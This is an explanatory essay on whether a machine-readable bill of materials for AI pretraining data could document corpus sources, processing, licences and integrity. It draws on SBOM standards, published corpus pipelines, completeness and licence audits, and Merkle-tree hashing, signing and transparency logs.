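# What a bill of materials for pretraining data could and could not guarantee

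## Ingredient lists for software, and how a training corpus is made

A data bill of materials is a structured, machine-readable list of the datasets behind an AI model, with the sources, processing, licences and identifiers of each. It mainly covers the data for pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of web pages, papers and computer code. Engineers call that collection the corpus. Outsiders seldom know in detail what a corpus contains, and an attacker who plants text in it (data poisoning) may change how the finished model behaves. The software industry already uses ingredient lists for its products, so a similar list for training data seems a natural thing to ask for.

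### The software bill of materials

Bills of materials began in factories. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) traces them back to First World War engineering drawings that itemised the parts of weapons, and to the IBM database that tracked millions of parts for the Apollo programme. Software followed in 2011, when a community project called SPDX offered a standard way to record the modules in a product and their licences, because programmers were building products from modules that other people had written under different terms. A rival format, CycloneDX, which focused on security flaws, appeared in 2018. A US executive order of May 2021 required software bills of materials (SBOMs) for software sold to federal agencies, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to keep theirs up to date.

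The most recent statement of what an SBOM should contain is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued on 29 July 2026 with 17 partner agencies from 14 countries. It replaces a US text from 2021 and defines an SBOM as a "nested inventory", which lists the software's components, the components of those components, and so on.

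The company that made the product usually writes the list, by running a tool over the source code or the finished program. A customer can also analyse a finished program and draw up an SBOM without the maker's help, which is why CISA separates the "author" of the list from the "producer" of the component. Organisations that build, buy or run software read these lists, and in practice they mostly use software to do it, because the volume is too great for people.

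Those readers mostly want to know whether a product contains a component that has just been found to be faulty. Suppose a serious flaw turns up in a small logging library, as happened with Log4Shell in 2021. A hospital that runs several hundred programs, few of which are advertised as using the library, has to find out which ones are exposed. If it has SBOMs on file, it can search them for the library's name and version instead of writing to its suppliers and waiting for replies.

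CISA lists 17 data fields, nine about the document itself and eight about each component. Four of the component fields carry most of the weight here:

- The hash is a short fixed-length fingerprint of a file that changes if any byte of the file changes. It lets the recipient check that the component in hand is the one on the list.
- The producer is the single organisation that created the component. Where nobody can tell who that was, the author should mark the component as being of unknown provenance.
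- The identifier is a key for looking the component up in other databases, such as those that record known vulnerabilities.
- The dependency field records that one component needs another in order to work. Chained together, these entries give the tree of parts within parts. CISA wants even copied-and-pasted code recorded in this way, as if the developer had made a named local copy of the project it came from.

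The 2026 text also adds a field for the author's digital signature, a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a key approved exactly these bytes. The recipient can use the signature to check who vouched for the list and that nobody has altered it since, but the signer may still have been wrong. An attestation is a signed statement about how somebody produced a file or a model. Provenance means where data came from and what happened to it on the way. For software, Zhang and colleagues describe it as verifiable metadata on who built something, how, and from what inputs.

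### Two rules about what is missing

The most demanding part of the 2026 text is its coverage rule, under which an SBOM should include every component of the product, including the components of components, with no depth at which the author can stop. The 2021 version asked only for the top layer. CISA's reason is that when someone finds a vulnerability in a component the list does not name, the recipient should be able to conclude that the vulnerability does not affect them. This requires far more than accurate entries, because one correct entry can show that a component is present, but only a complete list can show that one is absent.

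Under a companion rule, when required information is missing, the author should state whether they don't know it or are withholding it. Organisations had complained that the 2021 text's looser provision for "known unknowns" was ambiguous. A buyer would ask different follow-up questions in each case, and CISA adds that a recipient may treat an SBOM as incomplete if its author withholds essential data. The coverage rule could hardly work without this one, because a missing name is informative only if the author has marked where names might be missing.

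Neither rule comes with a test. CISA puts checks on accuracy and completeness outside the document's scope, and suggests that recipients use tools such as binary analysis to look for unlisted parts. It also asserts that tools have improved so much since 2021 that recipients can expect accurate data. The studies that Zhang and colleagues collected give less reason for confidence. In one, seven tools run on 50 popular Rust projects consistently found fewer components than Rust's own package manager had on record. In another, Nocera and colleagues looked at 186 open-source projects and found that only 7% of the SBOM files had all the fields then mandatory. Most of this evidence concerns open-source code and the older rules, so it may overstate or understate the quality of what a large vendor produces today. Still, inferring that an unlisted component is absent is only as reliable as the tool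 that made the list, and such lists are easier to make for software than for training data.

The 2026 text barely covers training data. CISA defines the component hash over an "executable" file, which a dataset is not, and an SBOM "may exclude non-code files". The document applies to AI software but adds no fields for it, and instead refers to separate guidance that the G7 countries published in May 2026. A company could therefore meet every minimum element for a chatbot without listing anything about the model's training data.

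### From web crawl to tokens

A corpus has a supply chain too, and a few developers document theirs openly. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, did so for its Olmo 3 models in *Olmo 3* (2025). Its corpus, Dolma 3, starts as most do with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The August 2026 crawl, for example, fetched 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains in two weeks, according to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026). The Olmo team used 104 such crawls, up to the end of 2024.

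| Stage of Dolma 3 | What remains |
|---|---|
| Text from 104 crawls | 252.6 billion documents |
| After rule-based filtering | about 38.7 billion documents |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion documents |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion documents |
| After cutting repeated passages | 9.7 billion documents |
| Pool, with PDFs, code and other sources added | 9.31 trillion tokens |
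| Final training mix | 5.93 trillion tokens, from 3.87 billion documents |

First, a program stripped the HTML from each page and kept what looked like prose. For part of the archive, the team instead reused text that an earlier project, DCLM, had extracted. The team then filtered the documents using rules and a small language classifier. The filters excluded pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, documents that fell outside limits on length or share of symbols, documents with too much internal repetition, and text that wasn't in English. Together, they removed about 85% of the documents.

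Deduplication took three passes. The first computed a hash of each document's text and dropped all exact copies, which came to 67% of what was left. The second, MinHash, grouped documents whose texts overlap heavily, such as the same article under two different page headers, and kept only the most recently crawled document in each group. The third cut repeated strings of 500 bytes or more from within documents, leaving at least one copy of each in the corpus. This removed a further 14% of the text by volume.

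Mixing determines how much of each kind of text the model trains on. The team sorted the web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality grades, trained many tiny models on different blends, and fitted a statistical model to predict which blend would do best. Web pages make up 76% of the tokens (word fragments) in the final mix, scientific PDFs about 14% and code about 7%. Mixing also repeats some text. The pool held 137 billion tokens of code and the final mix has 409 billion, so each code file appears about three times on average. The best web pages could appear up to seven times.

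Commercial corpora are larger. Reflection, a company that publishes its models' weights, reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it started with 245 billion raw web pages and had 97 billion left after removing exact copies. Excluding non-English text, those pages held 111 trillion tokens. Removing near-copies reduced that to 52.7 trillion, rule-based filters to 19.5 trillion and quality classifiers to 9.7 trillion. Beam trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, including code, PDFs, other added material and repetition. The web pages came from Common Crawl and "third-party providers" that Reflection does not name. Reflection presumably knows who they are, so under CISA's rule the entry would have to read "withheld".

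### What counts as a component

Software has a fairly settled unit, the package, which has a name, a maker and a version number. Text has no equally settled unit, and developers who publish inventories of training text have chosen different ones.

The most common choice of ingredient is the dataset. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), which describes a language model for Tamil, lists all 68 datasets in its corpus and gives each a licence class, such as "open" or "local" (the developers' own collection, which they do not redistribute). Such a list helps a lawyer check terms of use. But some datasets contain material from others. Olmo 3's arXiv papers come from a collection called Proof-Pile-2, which took them from another called RedPajama, and its FineMath pages were selected from Common Crawl, which also supplies its main web pool. A dependency tree can record these sources well enough, but overlap between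 datasets is harder to handle. The corpus in *OPEN-1B* (2026) draws on two filtered web collections, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu, and its developers did not remove the near-duplicates between them, so withdrawing one collection would leave some of its text in the other.

Other developers count storage files. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes a corpus of about 805 billion tokens stored in 806 hashed files, or shards. The hashes make tampering easy to detect, but a shard of a billion tokens is an arbitrary unit of storage, and its hash doesn't help someone find out whether it contains a particular newspaper or web forum.

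For that person the natural unit is the website, and for someone who has found a single malicious page it is the document. A list that identified each of the 3.87 billion documents in Olmo 3's mix by a 32-byte hash would fill about 124 gigabytes, which is a practical size. But an outsider who downloads the original document cannot expect its hash to match the listed one, because the text is processed before it reaches the model. Software strips the formatting and may cut some passages, and if the document is a PDF, another AI model transcribes it from an image of the page.

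A poisoner may need only a passage, which is smaller still. Reflection keeps records at this level. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes training sequences in which every span of tokens links to its source document, and a separate job checked those links before training began. Records this detailed are therefore feasible for a large commercial model. But Reflection's published breakdown of the corpus is only a table with five rows, including "English web" and "Code".

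Deduplication undermines the inference that CISA's coverage rule is meant to support. Suppose a poisoned article appears on one site and a second site copies it. The pipeline keeps only one copy. If it keeps the second site's, an accurate list of the websites in the corpus will omit the first site, and a reader who learns that the first site was compromised will wrongly conclude that the corpus is clean. This situation is not rare, since two thirds of the filtered documents in *Olmo 3* were exact copies of others. A reader can also wrongly conclude that the corpus is poisoned, because the third pass may have cut the poisoned passage from a document that is still on the list. To support the inference, a list would have to include the addresses of the discarded copies as well as the kept ones, or let the reader search by text instead of by source.

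### Five claims

People who ask for a data bill of materials may want it to support any of five different claims, and each claim needs its own evidence.

1. The list is complete. Every source that went into the corpus appears on it, at whatever level of detail the list adopts, and the author has marked the gaps.
2. The stored files match the list. Somebody holding the files can check this with hashes.
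3. The files came from the stated sources. A hash cannot settle this, because a forged page has a hash just as a genuine one does.
4. The developer trained the model on those files and on nothing else. Even a very open project has to be careful here. The Olmo team describes its released training mixes as "reconstructions" of the data sampled during the actual runs, and it stopped training its larger model after 5.5 trillion of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the mix.
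5. The contents are harmless. No field in CISA's minimum elements addresses this. In software, the SBOM leaves it to separate databases of known vulnerabilities, which the recipient searches using the component's name and identifier. A poisoned web page that nobody has yet noticed is in no such database, and it can sit in a corpus for which the other four claims are all true.

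## What the record contains and how complete real records are

People documented datasets in prose before anyone proposed a bill of materials for them. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrowed its idea from electronics, where even a cheap component comes with a sheet of operating conditions and test results. It lists questions for a dataset's creators: why they made it, what is in it, how they collected and cleaned it, what people should and shouldn't use it for, and who will maintain it. The answers are free text, and Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill them in because they hoped the exercise would make creators stop and think.

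Google's *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) are also meant for human readers but have a more regular layout. They summarise a dataset in standard blocks, so that a non-specialist can find the same facts in the same place on every card.

A customer who wants to search the records of several hundred AI products for one dataset needs named fields with predictable contents. Somebody has to decide which of the old questions become fields.

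### From questions to fields

A working group for SPDX, one of the two main SBOM formats, decided over about three years which fields an AIBOM should contain. (An AIBOM is an SBOM extended to cover an AI system's models, datasets and training details.) *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. By May 2024 the group had met 82 times, with 92 participants who included engineers, academics and licensing lawyers. It considered 103 candidate fields, some of them taken from datasheets and from model cards, which are short documents on what a model is for and how well it works. The group accepted a field only if it was relevant, there was a way to represent it, and members agreed that it was necessary.

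SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, has 18 fields for datasets, six of them required. They cover origin and collection, size and structure, preprocessing, intended use, and known biases or sensitive contents. Its designers put adoption ahead of completeness, so they mainly required information that projects were likely to have already. That was probably the only way to get anyone to use the format, but it tends to leave optional the information that is hardest to collect, such as which pages of a web crawl survived filtering. Even the basics take some learning. *Implementing AI Bill of Materials (AI BOM) with SPDX 3.0* (Bennet, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025) takes 71 pages to explain how to write these records.

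The conformance rules in SPDX's *Dataset* profile require every dataset to have exactly one "declared" licence and one "concluded" licence. The declared licence is the one the dataset's makers state. The concluded licence is the one the record's author believes applies after looking into it, so the author can record a disagreement with the makers. The format is less strict about the type of data, since SPDX's *DatasetType* list includes "noAssertion" for data whose type is not known.

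CycloneDX, the rival format, lets authors record a dataset in two ways. OWASP, the security non-profit behind the format, explains both in its *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026. An author can add a few lines to the model's own entry, giving the dataset's name, a label such as "public" or "private", and a link, or can make the dataset a separate component with its own identifier, history and attestations. OWASP prefers the full component for most security and compliance purposes, and suggests the shorter form for private data and for filtered subsets used in fine-tuning or testing. In its example, a fictional health company lists its patient records by name, marks them "private" and links to an address that outsiders probably cannot open, so they learn little except that the dataset exists.

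The guide's example of full components contains two mistakes. It lists two public datasets, UltraFeedback and one from the company Snorkel AI, but gives both UltraFeedback's name. It also gives the Snorkel AI dataset the identifier of a model the company published instead of the dataset's own, so a program that looked it up would find the model. Checking software would probably miss both mistakes, since two components can share a name and the identifier is in the right format.

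### The ten dataset elements

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published voluntary guidance listing the information an SBOM for AI should hold, whichever format it uses. Cybersecurity agencies from the seven countries wrote it with the European Commission. It sorts the information into seven clusters, including models, infrastructure and security controls. The dataset cluster has ten elements, some of which suit a web crawl much better than others.

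| Element | What the author enters | For a filtered web crawl |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The name its creator gave it | Easy |
| Description | Its use in training or evaluation; whether it is private | Easy |
| Content | Subject matter, structure and file format | "Web text" is true but vague |
| Identifier | Something that picks it out uniquely, such as a web address | Easy for the original crawl, harder for an unpublished filtered copy |
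| Hash | A cryptographic hash of the dataset | Needs a convention, because there are many files |
| Provenance | Sources, collection, processing and labelling; the creator; how any synthetic data was made | One line or several billion |
| Statistical properties | Mean, variance, skewness and so on, where relevant | Better suited to tables of numbers |
| Sensitivity | Whether it includes personal, copyrighted, medical or other sensitive data | Very likely most of these at once |
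| Dependency relationship | Software used to make and maintain it; any dataset it largely derives from | Text extractors, filters, classifiers, and the crawl itself |
| Licence | A link to the licence | Each page may have its own terms |

The hash is the most awkward field. The working group defines it only as the hash "of the dataset", and gives the example of "the hash over the dataset file". This makes sense for a spreadsheet, but a web-scale corpus is split into many files at arbitrary boundaries. A developer can reasonably hash each file and then hash the list of hashes. But a second developer who holds the same text in a different order or with different compression will get a different value, and neither can tell from the hashes that the texts match. If the group wants these hashes to be comparable, it will have to specify how to compute them.

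A model's entry has separate elements for the hash algorithm, the version and the time of the last update, but a dataset's entry has none of these. Without the algorithm, a reader cannot tell whether SHA-256 or SHA3-256 produced a 64-character hash. The missing version may matter more, since people revise public datasets and keep the name. Authors who think of it can put a version in the identifier, as OWASP does in its examples.

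The ten elements also have no obvious place to record how much of a dataset the developer used, or how many times. Some developers repeat a source, as Olmo 3's did with code, and others drop most of it. The group doesn't specify where one dataset stops and another begins. Its elements supplement the general SBOM ones, so CISA's rule that the list should name every component presumably applies, but an author could satisfy it with a single component called "web data".

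The working group writes that an SBOM for AI is "not sufficient" by itself to improve cybersecurity, and that organisations have to connect it to vulnerability scanners, security advisories and similar tools. Those tools exist for the software in an AI system. A tool that warned about bad training text would have to identify the text by dataset, website or page, and it could only match the warning to a record that was at least as detailed.

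### One slice of a web crawl at three levels

Suppose a developer takes the English-language health pages from Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl, filters them, removes duplicates and trains a model on the rest. The developer could describe this slice in any of the following ways. The figures are invented.

| Level | The entry | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | "English health pages. Source: Common Crawl, August 2026. Text extraction, language and quality filters, deduplication. 41 million documents. Licence varies by page." | Whether the developer used this crawl, and what kind of processing it went through |
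| Domain | A clinic's domain name. 1,204 pages kept of 3,310 crawled, with the first and last fetch times. | Whether a given website contributed, how much, and roughly when |
| Document | The address of the clinic's measles page, its fetch time and its position in the archive. A hash of the page as fetched and another of the text after processing. The addresses of two discarded copies. Used twice. | Whether a given page contributed, in which version, and what the developer did to it |

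The dataset entry can rule out that a page reached the model through this slice, but it can't confirm that the model was trained on the page. Common Crawl publishes an index of what it fetched, so anyone can look up a page. If the page isn't in the August crawl, it cannot have reached the model through this slice. But filters and deduplication remove nearly all the pages that are in the crawl. In Olmo 3's pipeline, about one web document in 26 survived them. A newspaper that wants to know whether a company trained on its articles, or a security team that has just found a malicious page, can therefore learn from a dataset-level record only that a page in the crawl was possibly used.

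A list of all the domains in the August crawl would take only about 1.7 gigabytes, at 50 bytes per domain. The clinic could find itself on that list. If somebody hijacked the clinic's website for a weekend, the fetch times would show whether the crawler could have visited during those days, which domain names alone would not. The list is least useful for big platforms. A blogging service may have millions of authors under one domain, and every large web corpus includes pages from it, so no author could learn from the listing whether their own writing was included.

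With a document-level entry, the reader can use the archive position to find the exact copy of the page that Common Crawl stored, hash it, and compare the result with the first hash. If the developer has published its processing code, the reader can run it on that copy and check the output against the second hash. The entry includes both hashes because a web page seldom matches the cleaned-up text in a corpus. It also names the discarded copies, so a search for either of their addresses will find the page. At perhaps 200 bytes per document, a list of everything in Olmo 3's mix would take up roughly 770 gigabytes, which is inconvenient as a public download but small compared with the corpus and an ordinary amount of storage for a company.

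A developer can publish less detail than it records. It could publish the dataset entry and use the document list to answer questions, so the security team could send an address and get a yes or no. This would be much more useful than the dataset entry alone, though the team would have to trust the answer. Developers face the same choice about detail in the public summaries that some laws now require. Document-level records seem clearly best for finding bad data, and domain-level records are a fair substitute when a website is small and has one owner.

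### What published records contain

Few developers have reached the point where this choice arises. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, looked at what information can be assembled today about the models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them. They collected records of 2,942,466 models and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They then used an OWASP tool to generate an AIBOM in CycloneDX format for each model from its page and files. Because the tool wrote these AIBOMs rather than the models' publishers, the study shows how much a machine can extract from the publishers' documentation.

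The tool scores each file out of 100. It sorts the fields into five categories, takes the fraction of fields present in each, multiplies it by the category's weight, and adds up the results:

score = P × Σ wᵢ × (fields presentᵢ / fields in categoryᵢ)

P is a penalty for missing "critical" or "important" fields. Two or three missing critical fields reduce the score by 10%, and four or more reduce it by 20%. Five or more missing important fields reduce it by 5%, which is added to any penalty for critical fields.

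| Category | Weight | Average share of fields present | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.0 |
| Basic identification | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |

These points add up to 57.0. The mean score was 54.31, so penalties took off a little under three points on average. Scores ranged from 46.6 to 68.7.

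A score of 54 overstates how complete a record is, because every file starts with 20 points for four required fields: the name of the format, its version, the file's serial number and the file's own version number. These fields describe only the file, and the tool can fill them in without any information about the model. The formal standard requires even less. The schema for CycloneDX 1.7 requires only the format's name and version at the top level, so a file containing nothing else is valid. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* likewise makes the serial number and file version optional.

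*A Dataset of Software Bill of Materials for Evaluating SBOM Consumption Tools* (2025) points out that most fields in both formats are optional, so whoever writes a record chooses fields to suit its intended use. This is reasonable, because people use the same formats for hardware, software and models, to track licences or vulnerabilities, and no single job needs every field. But it means that "valid" tells a reader only that a program can read the file. Asking for "a valid AIBOM" therefore guarantees a regulator or customer almost no information, and they need to name the fields they want.

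The results for individual fields are more informative than the score. Erfan and colleagues found a licence for 73% of the models and at least some mention of datasets for 39% (38,542). Technical limitations appeared for 17% and a safety assessment for 10%. Nearly every file had a description, but all except 211 of the descriptions were placeholder text. Models with a research paper did better, with 65% declaring datasets, compared with 35% of those without one.

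Some of these numbers probably reflect the tool more than the publishers. The fields for intended use and ethical considerations were empty in all 97,940 files. Model cards exist partly to describe intended use, so it is unlikely that no publisher had written about it. More likely, the tool missed the text or put it somewhere else, and Erfan and colleagues accept that the limits of its extraction may affect which fields appear. The information is still missing for a reader who wants machine-readable records, but a better parser could recover part of it without more work from publishers.

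The figure for datasets, on the other hand, may overstate how much publishers disclose. Many repositories on Hugging Face hold a compressed or fine-tuned copy of somebody else's model, and their publishers may declare only the data they added. A publisher who names one dataset out of 50 also counts the same as one who names all 50. So the share of models with a reasonably full list of their pretraining data must be well below 39%, and the study gives no way to estimate how far below. The study also checks only whether a field is filled in. Erfan and colleagues inspected 100 files by hand to confirm that their software had copied the scores correctly, but they did not check whether the entries were true.

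### Whether the entries are accurate

Licences provide the best evidence on accuracy, because a licence is a short fact that a dataset's creators have usually published somewhere. In *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023), lawyers and machine-learning researchers audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 collections. They searched the web pages, code repositories and papers where each dataset had appeared to find the licence its creators had chosen, then compared it with what popular hosting sites displayed. The sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. On Hugging Face, the licence shown was often more permissive than the one the creators had chosen.

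The audited datasets were mostly for fine-tuning, and such datasets are small and have identifiable authors. The hosting sites may have improved since 2023, but if the people who post datasets get the licence wrong this often, there is little reason to expect more accuracy in a field such as provenance, which takes far more work to fill in and is hard for an outsider to check. The audit also shows why SPDX's two licence entries are useful. The hosting site's label would go under "declared" only if the dataset's creators had declared it, and the auditors' finding would go under "concluded".

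A later audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), examined nearly 4,000 datasets and found a problem that correct labels do not solve. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences themselves, but over 80% of the source content in the widely used datasets carried restrictions on commercial use. An entry that gives a dataset's licence can therefore be accurate, and a company that relies on it could still break the terms of most of the content. A reader can see this only if the record covers at least the individual sources.

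### A record that admits its gaps

Most records don't identify their weak parts. *IndustryLLM* (Xu, Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It is the documentation of an open-weight model for industrial purchasing, which a team at Alibaba released in September 2026. It describes a corpus of about 100 billion tokens in four classes, in a table with a column for the information that is not available about each class.

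That column of missing information is long. For the 25 billion tokens of filtered web text, it includes the cut-off date, the mix of languages and how the team removed duplicates. For 10 billion tokens of Alibaba's own marketplace records, it includes the range of dates. For the largest class, 60 billion tokens of "general corpus", it includes the names of the datasets. The team trained for several passes over the data and has no figures for how often each part appeared in training. It has released no list of individual sources, and it marks the hash of its final list of rewritten texts as unavailable.

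Before training, other AI models rewrote more than 40 million documents, about 20 billion tokens. In one example, they turned a scrappy online exchange about optical fibre and broadband into an encyclopaedia article, and added dates, signal-loss figures and speed thresholds that were not in the original. *IndustryLLM* lists the errors in the result, including a confusion between two angles in the physics. A record that gave the original web page as the source would be only partly true, and someone who went back to the page would not find that error there. The G7's provenance element covers how a developer made its synthetic data, but the team's records don't show whether a rewritten document replaced its original in the corpus or was added alongside it.

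Most companies would have published only the four token counts, so the column is an improvement. It lets readers see that they can't use the record to search for a particular website, so they won't assume that a site the record doesn't mention is absent from the data. Similarly, the purchasing system that the team proposes must treat a requirement as "unknown", never as satisfied, when a supplier hasn't provided a certificate. Readers of a data record would benefit from applying the same rule.

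"Not available" is still ambiguous in the way that CISA's rule on missing information is meant to prevent. Someone at Alibaba can presumably find the dates of the company's own sales records, so that entry may mean that the dates were withheld, or only that nobody looked. The tables also have no entry for the data used to train Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, the existing model that the team started from. The four classes cover only the training that the team added.

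## What hashes and signatures prove about a corpus

Alibaba's team published no hash of its final list of rewritten texts, so nobody can check later whether the list has changed. The developer of an unsigned record can edit it undetected, and so can anyone who breaks into the server that holds it. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, warn that an attacker could forge the list of components. Hashes and signatures make such edits and forgeries detectable with little computation, even for billions of documents, but they don't show whether the original record was accurate.

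### From ten billion documents to one root

Suppose a developer has a finished corpus of 10 billion documents and first computes a hash of each one. With SHA-256, the usual choice, every hash is 32 bytes long, so the 10 billion hashes take up 320 gigabytes. Nobody knows how to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

The developer then combines them in a Merkle tree. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which halves their number, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, is left. With four documents the tree looks like this:

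```
             root
            /    \
         h12      h34
        /   \    /   \
      h1    h2  h3    h4
      |     |   |     |
    doc 1 doc 2 doc 3 doc 4
```

Changing one character of document 3 changes h3, and therefore h34 and the root. The 32-byte root thus commits the developer to every byte of the corpus.

To prove that document 3 is in the corpus, the developer provides h4, the hash of document 4, and h12, the combined hash of documents 1 and 2. The checker hashes document 3 to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with the root. The checker never sees the other documents. A tree of 10 billion documents needs 34 levels, so the proof is at most 34 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 1,088 bytes.

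Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for public logs of website certificates, give exact rules for building such a tree:

leaf = H(0x00 ‖ document)

parent = H(0x01 ‖ left child ‖ right child)

H is the hash function and ‖ means joining end to end. The extra leading byte distinguishes leaves from parents. Without it, somebody could pass off the 64 bytes of h1 and h2 as a document in the corpus. The rules also fix the shape of the tree for any number of leaves, so two people who start with the same hashes in the same order get the same root. If they sort the hashes first, how each of them split the text into files doesn't matter. The G7's "hash of the dataset" needs a convention roughly like this.

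A developer also has to choose what goes into each leaf. If it hashes only the text, it can later change the stated source or licence without affecting the root. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) avoids this by hashing each training example together with its source, licence and a digest of the preprocessing. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) includes the label of each audio example, so flipping one label changes the root. The disadvantage is that two developers who hold the same text but record different metadata will get different roots.

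### Signing and logging the root

The root alone doesn't show who computed it, so the developer signs it. Traditionally, the developer had to keep a private key safe for years, but Sigstore, an open-source signing service, makes that unnecessary. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the procedure for models. The training job proves its identity, for example through a company account, and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate then go into a public log. Whoever checks the signature has to specify the identity they expect, because anyone can get a certificate for their own account and sign anything.

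A developer could still sign two different roots and show one to a regulator and the other to customers, or sign a new root after a newspaper complains and date it to the previous year. A transparency log makes both hard to hide. The log is a public list that its operator can add to but not edit, and the operator returns a signed timestamp for each entry. The list is stored as a Merkle tree with the entries as leaves. As it grows, the operator can supply a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that the new tree begins with everything in the old one. For a log of a million entries, the proof contains at most 21 hashes.

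Web browsers already depend on such logs. The companies that issue website certificates submit them to a log, and a website's owner can search it for certificates they never requested. A log of corpus roots would be less informative, because it would hold 32 bytes per corpus instead of the contents. A clinic could see that a company had logged a new corpus in March, but it would have to ask the company whether the corpus included the clinic's pages.

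The operator of a log can cheat too, by showing different versions to different people, so Laurie and colleagues tell users to treat each log as a trusted third party. The IETF's *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), a draft from the body that writes internet standards, reduces the trust required by having other parties check that the log is operating correctly, add their own signatures and, if they wish, keep a copy. A log of corpora could use the same arrangement, and running it would take few resources, since even a busy developer would have few roots to post.

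A company can also use the root internally, without publishing anything. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, the training program checks the root before it loads any data and stops if it doesn't match. This detects tampering with the files between the data team's storage and the training cluster.

### Proving that a document is absent

The newspaper may instead want proof that its article is not in the corpus. The popular approach is to sort the leaves. *Why you should probably never sort your Merkle tree's leaves* (2023) illustrates this with the numbers 2, 3, 6, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 14. To show that 8 is absent, the developer gives inclusion proofs for 7 and 9. Their positions show that they are neighbours, so 8 can't be in the tree if it is sorted. In a corpus the numbers would be document hashes, and the two proofs would come to about 2 kilobytes.

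This works only if the developer sorted the leaves. A dishonest developer can put 7 next to 9 and hide 8 at the far end of the tree, then use the same root to prove to one person that 8 is present and to another that it is absent. In 2000, cryptographers pointed out this weakness in a 1998 scheme for listing cancelled certificates. The weakness hardly matters on a blockchain, where many computers have to agree on the root, but it matters a great deal for a corpus, because the company that builds the tree may have something to hide.

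One sound alternative is for the developer to hash each branch together with the smallest and largest values under it, so that a misplaced leaf contradicts the ranges above it. Another is to use a structure in which a document's hash determines its position. Laurie and Kasper's *Revocation Transparency* describes an extreme version with 2²⁵⁶ leaves, one for every possible hash, each holding a 1 or a 0. Nobody could compute such a tree leaf by leaf, but nearly all of its branches are empty, and empty branches at the same level are identical, so a program has to hash only one per level. More simply, an auditor with access to the full 320-gigabyte list can read it once and confirm that it is in order.

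Laurie and Kasper also warn that an operator could remove an entry, show one user the resulting root, and then put the entry back. The same risk applies to any corpus that changes over time. They propose logging every new root, so that the temporary version becomes public too.

All these methods prove only that one exact sequence of bytes is absent. If the developer's software replaced a single curly quotation mark in the article with a straight one, the proof of absence will be valid even though the corpus contains the article. Since processing alters nearly every web page, honest developers would produce misleading proofs by accident, and a dishonest developer could produce one deliberately just by adding a space.

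A developer could instead hash a simplified text, without capitals, punctuation or line breaks, and publish the rules so that outsiders could do the same. The hashes would then match despite a changed quotation mark, but not despite a missing paragraph. Hashing every overlapping 50-word passage would still produce matches if a paragraph were missing, but at 1,000 words per document it would take nearly 10 trillion hashes, or about 300 terabytes, and would still miss paraphrases. A hash tree sorted by web address could prove that the record lists no page from a given domain, but the developer may have recorded addresses incorrectly, or the same text may have come from another site. A text search by an auditor would be a better way to look for an article rather than an exact file.

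### The tools in use

AI companies today mostly sign finished models. The main format is OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signer lists the hash of every file in a bundle, and one signature covers the list. The bundle can include datasets as well as weights. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and OpenSSF has built the format into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data.

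The work on corpora is at an earlier stage. Maruseac and colleagues list training data sources among the details they want to add to the format, and Sigstore describes datasets as a future extension. A flat list of hashes works for a model with a few dozen files, and would work for the 806 shards behind the Metis models. It would work badly for 10 billion documents, because a reader would need the whole list to check one entry.

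Two projects from conventional software cover the processing steps. In-toto defines a common format for attestations, each tied to a file by the file's hash. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what an attestation about how a build system made a file should contain, and grades how hard it would be to forge. A corpus fits this scheme fairly well if each processing step counts as a build. The text extraction system would sign a statement listing the crawl files it read, the version of the code it ran and the text files it wrote. The deduplication system would then sign its own statement, with the hashes of those text files as inputs. A talk at SciPy (2025), a conference on scientific computing, proposed combining SLSA with model signing and model cards so that people could ask which datasets a model was trained on. If the developer runs the build system, though, relying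 on its attestations still means trusting the developer.

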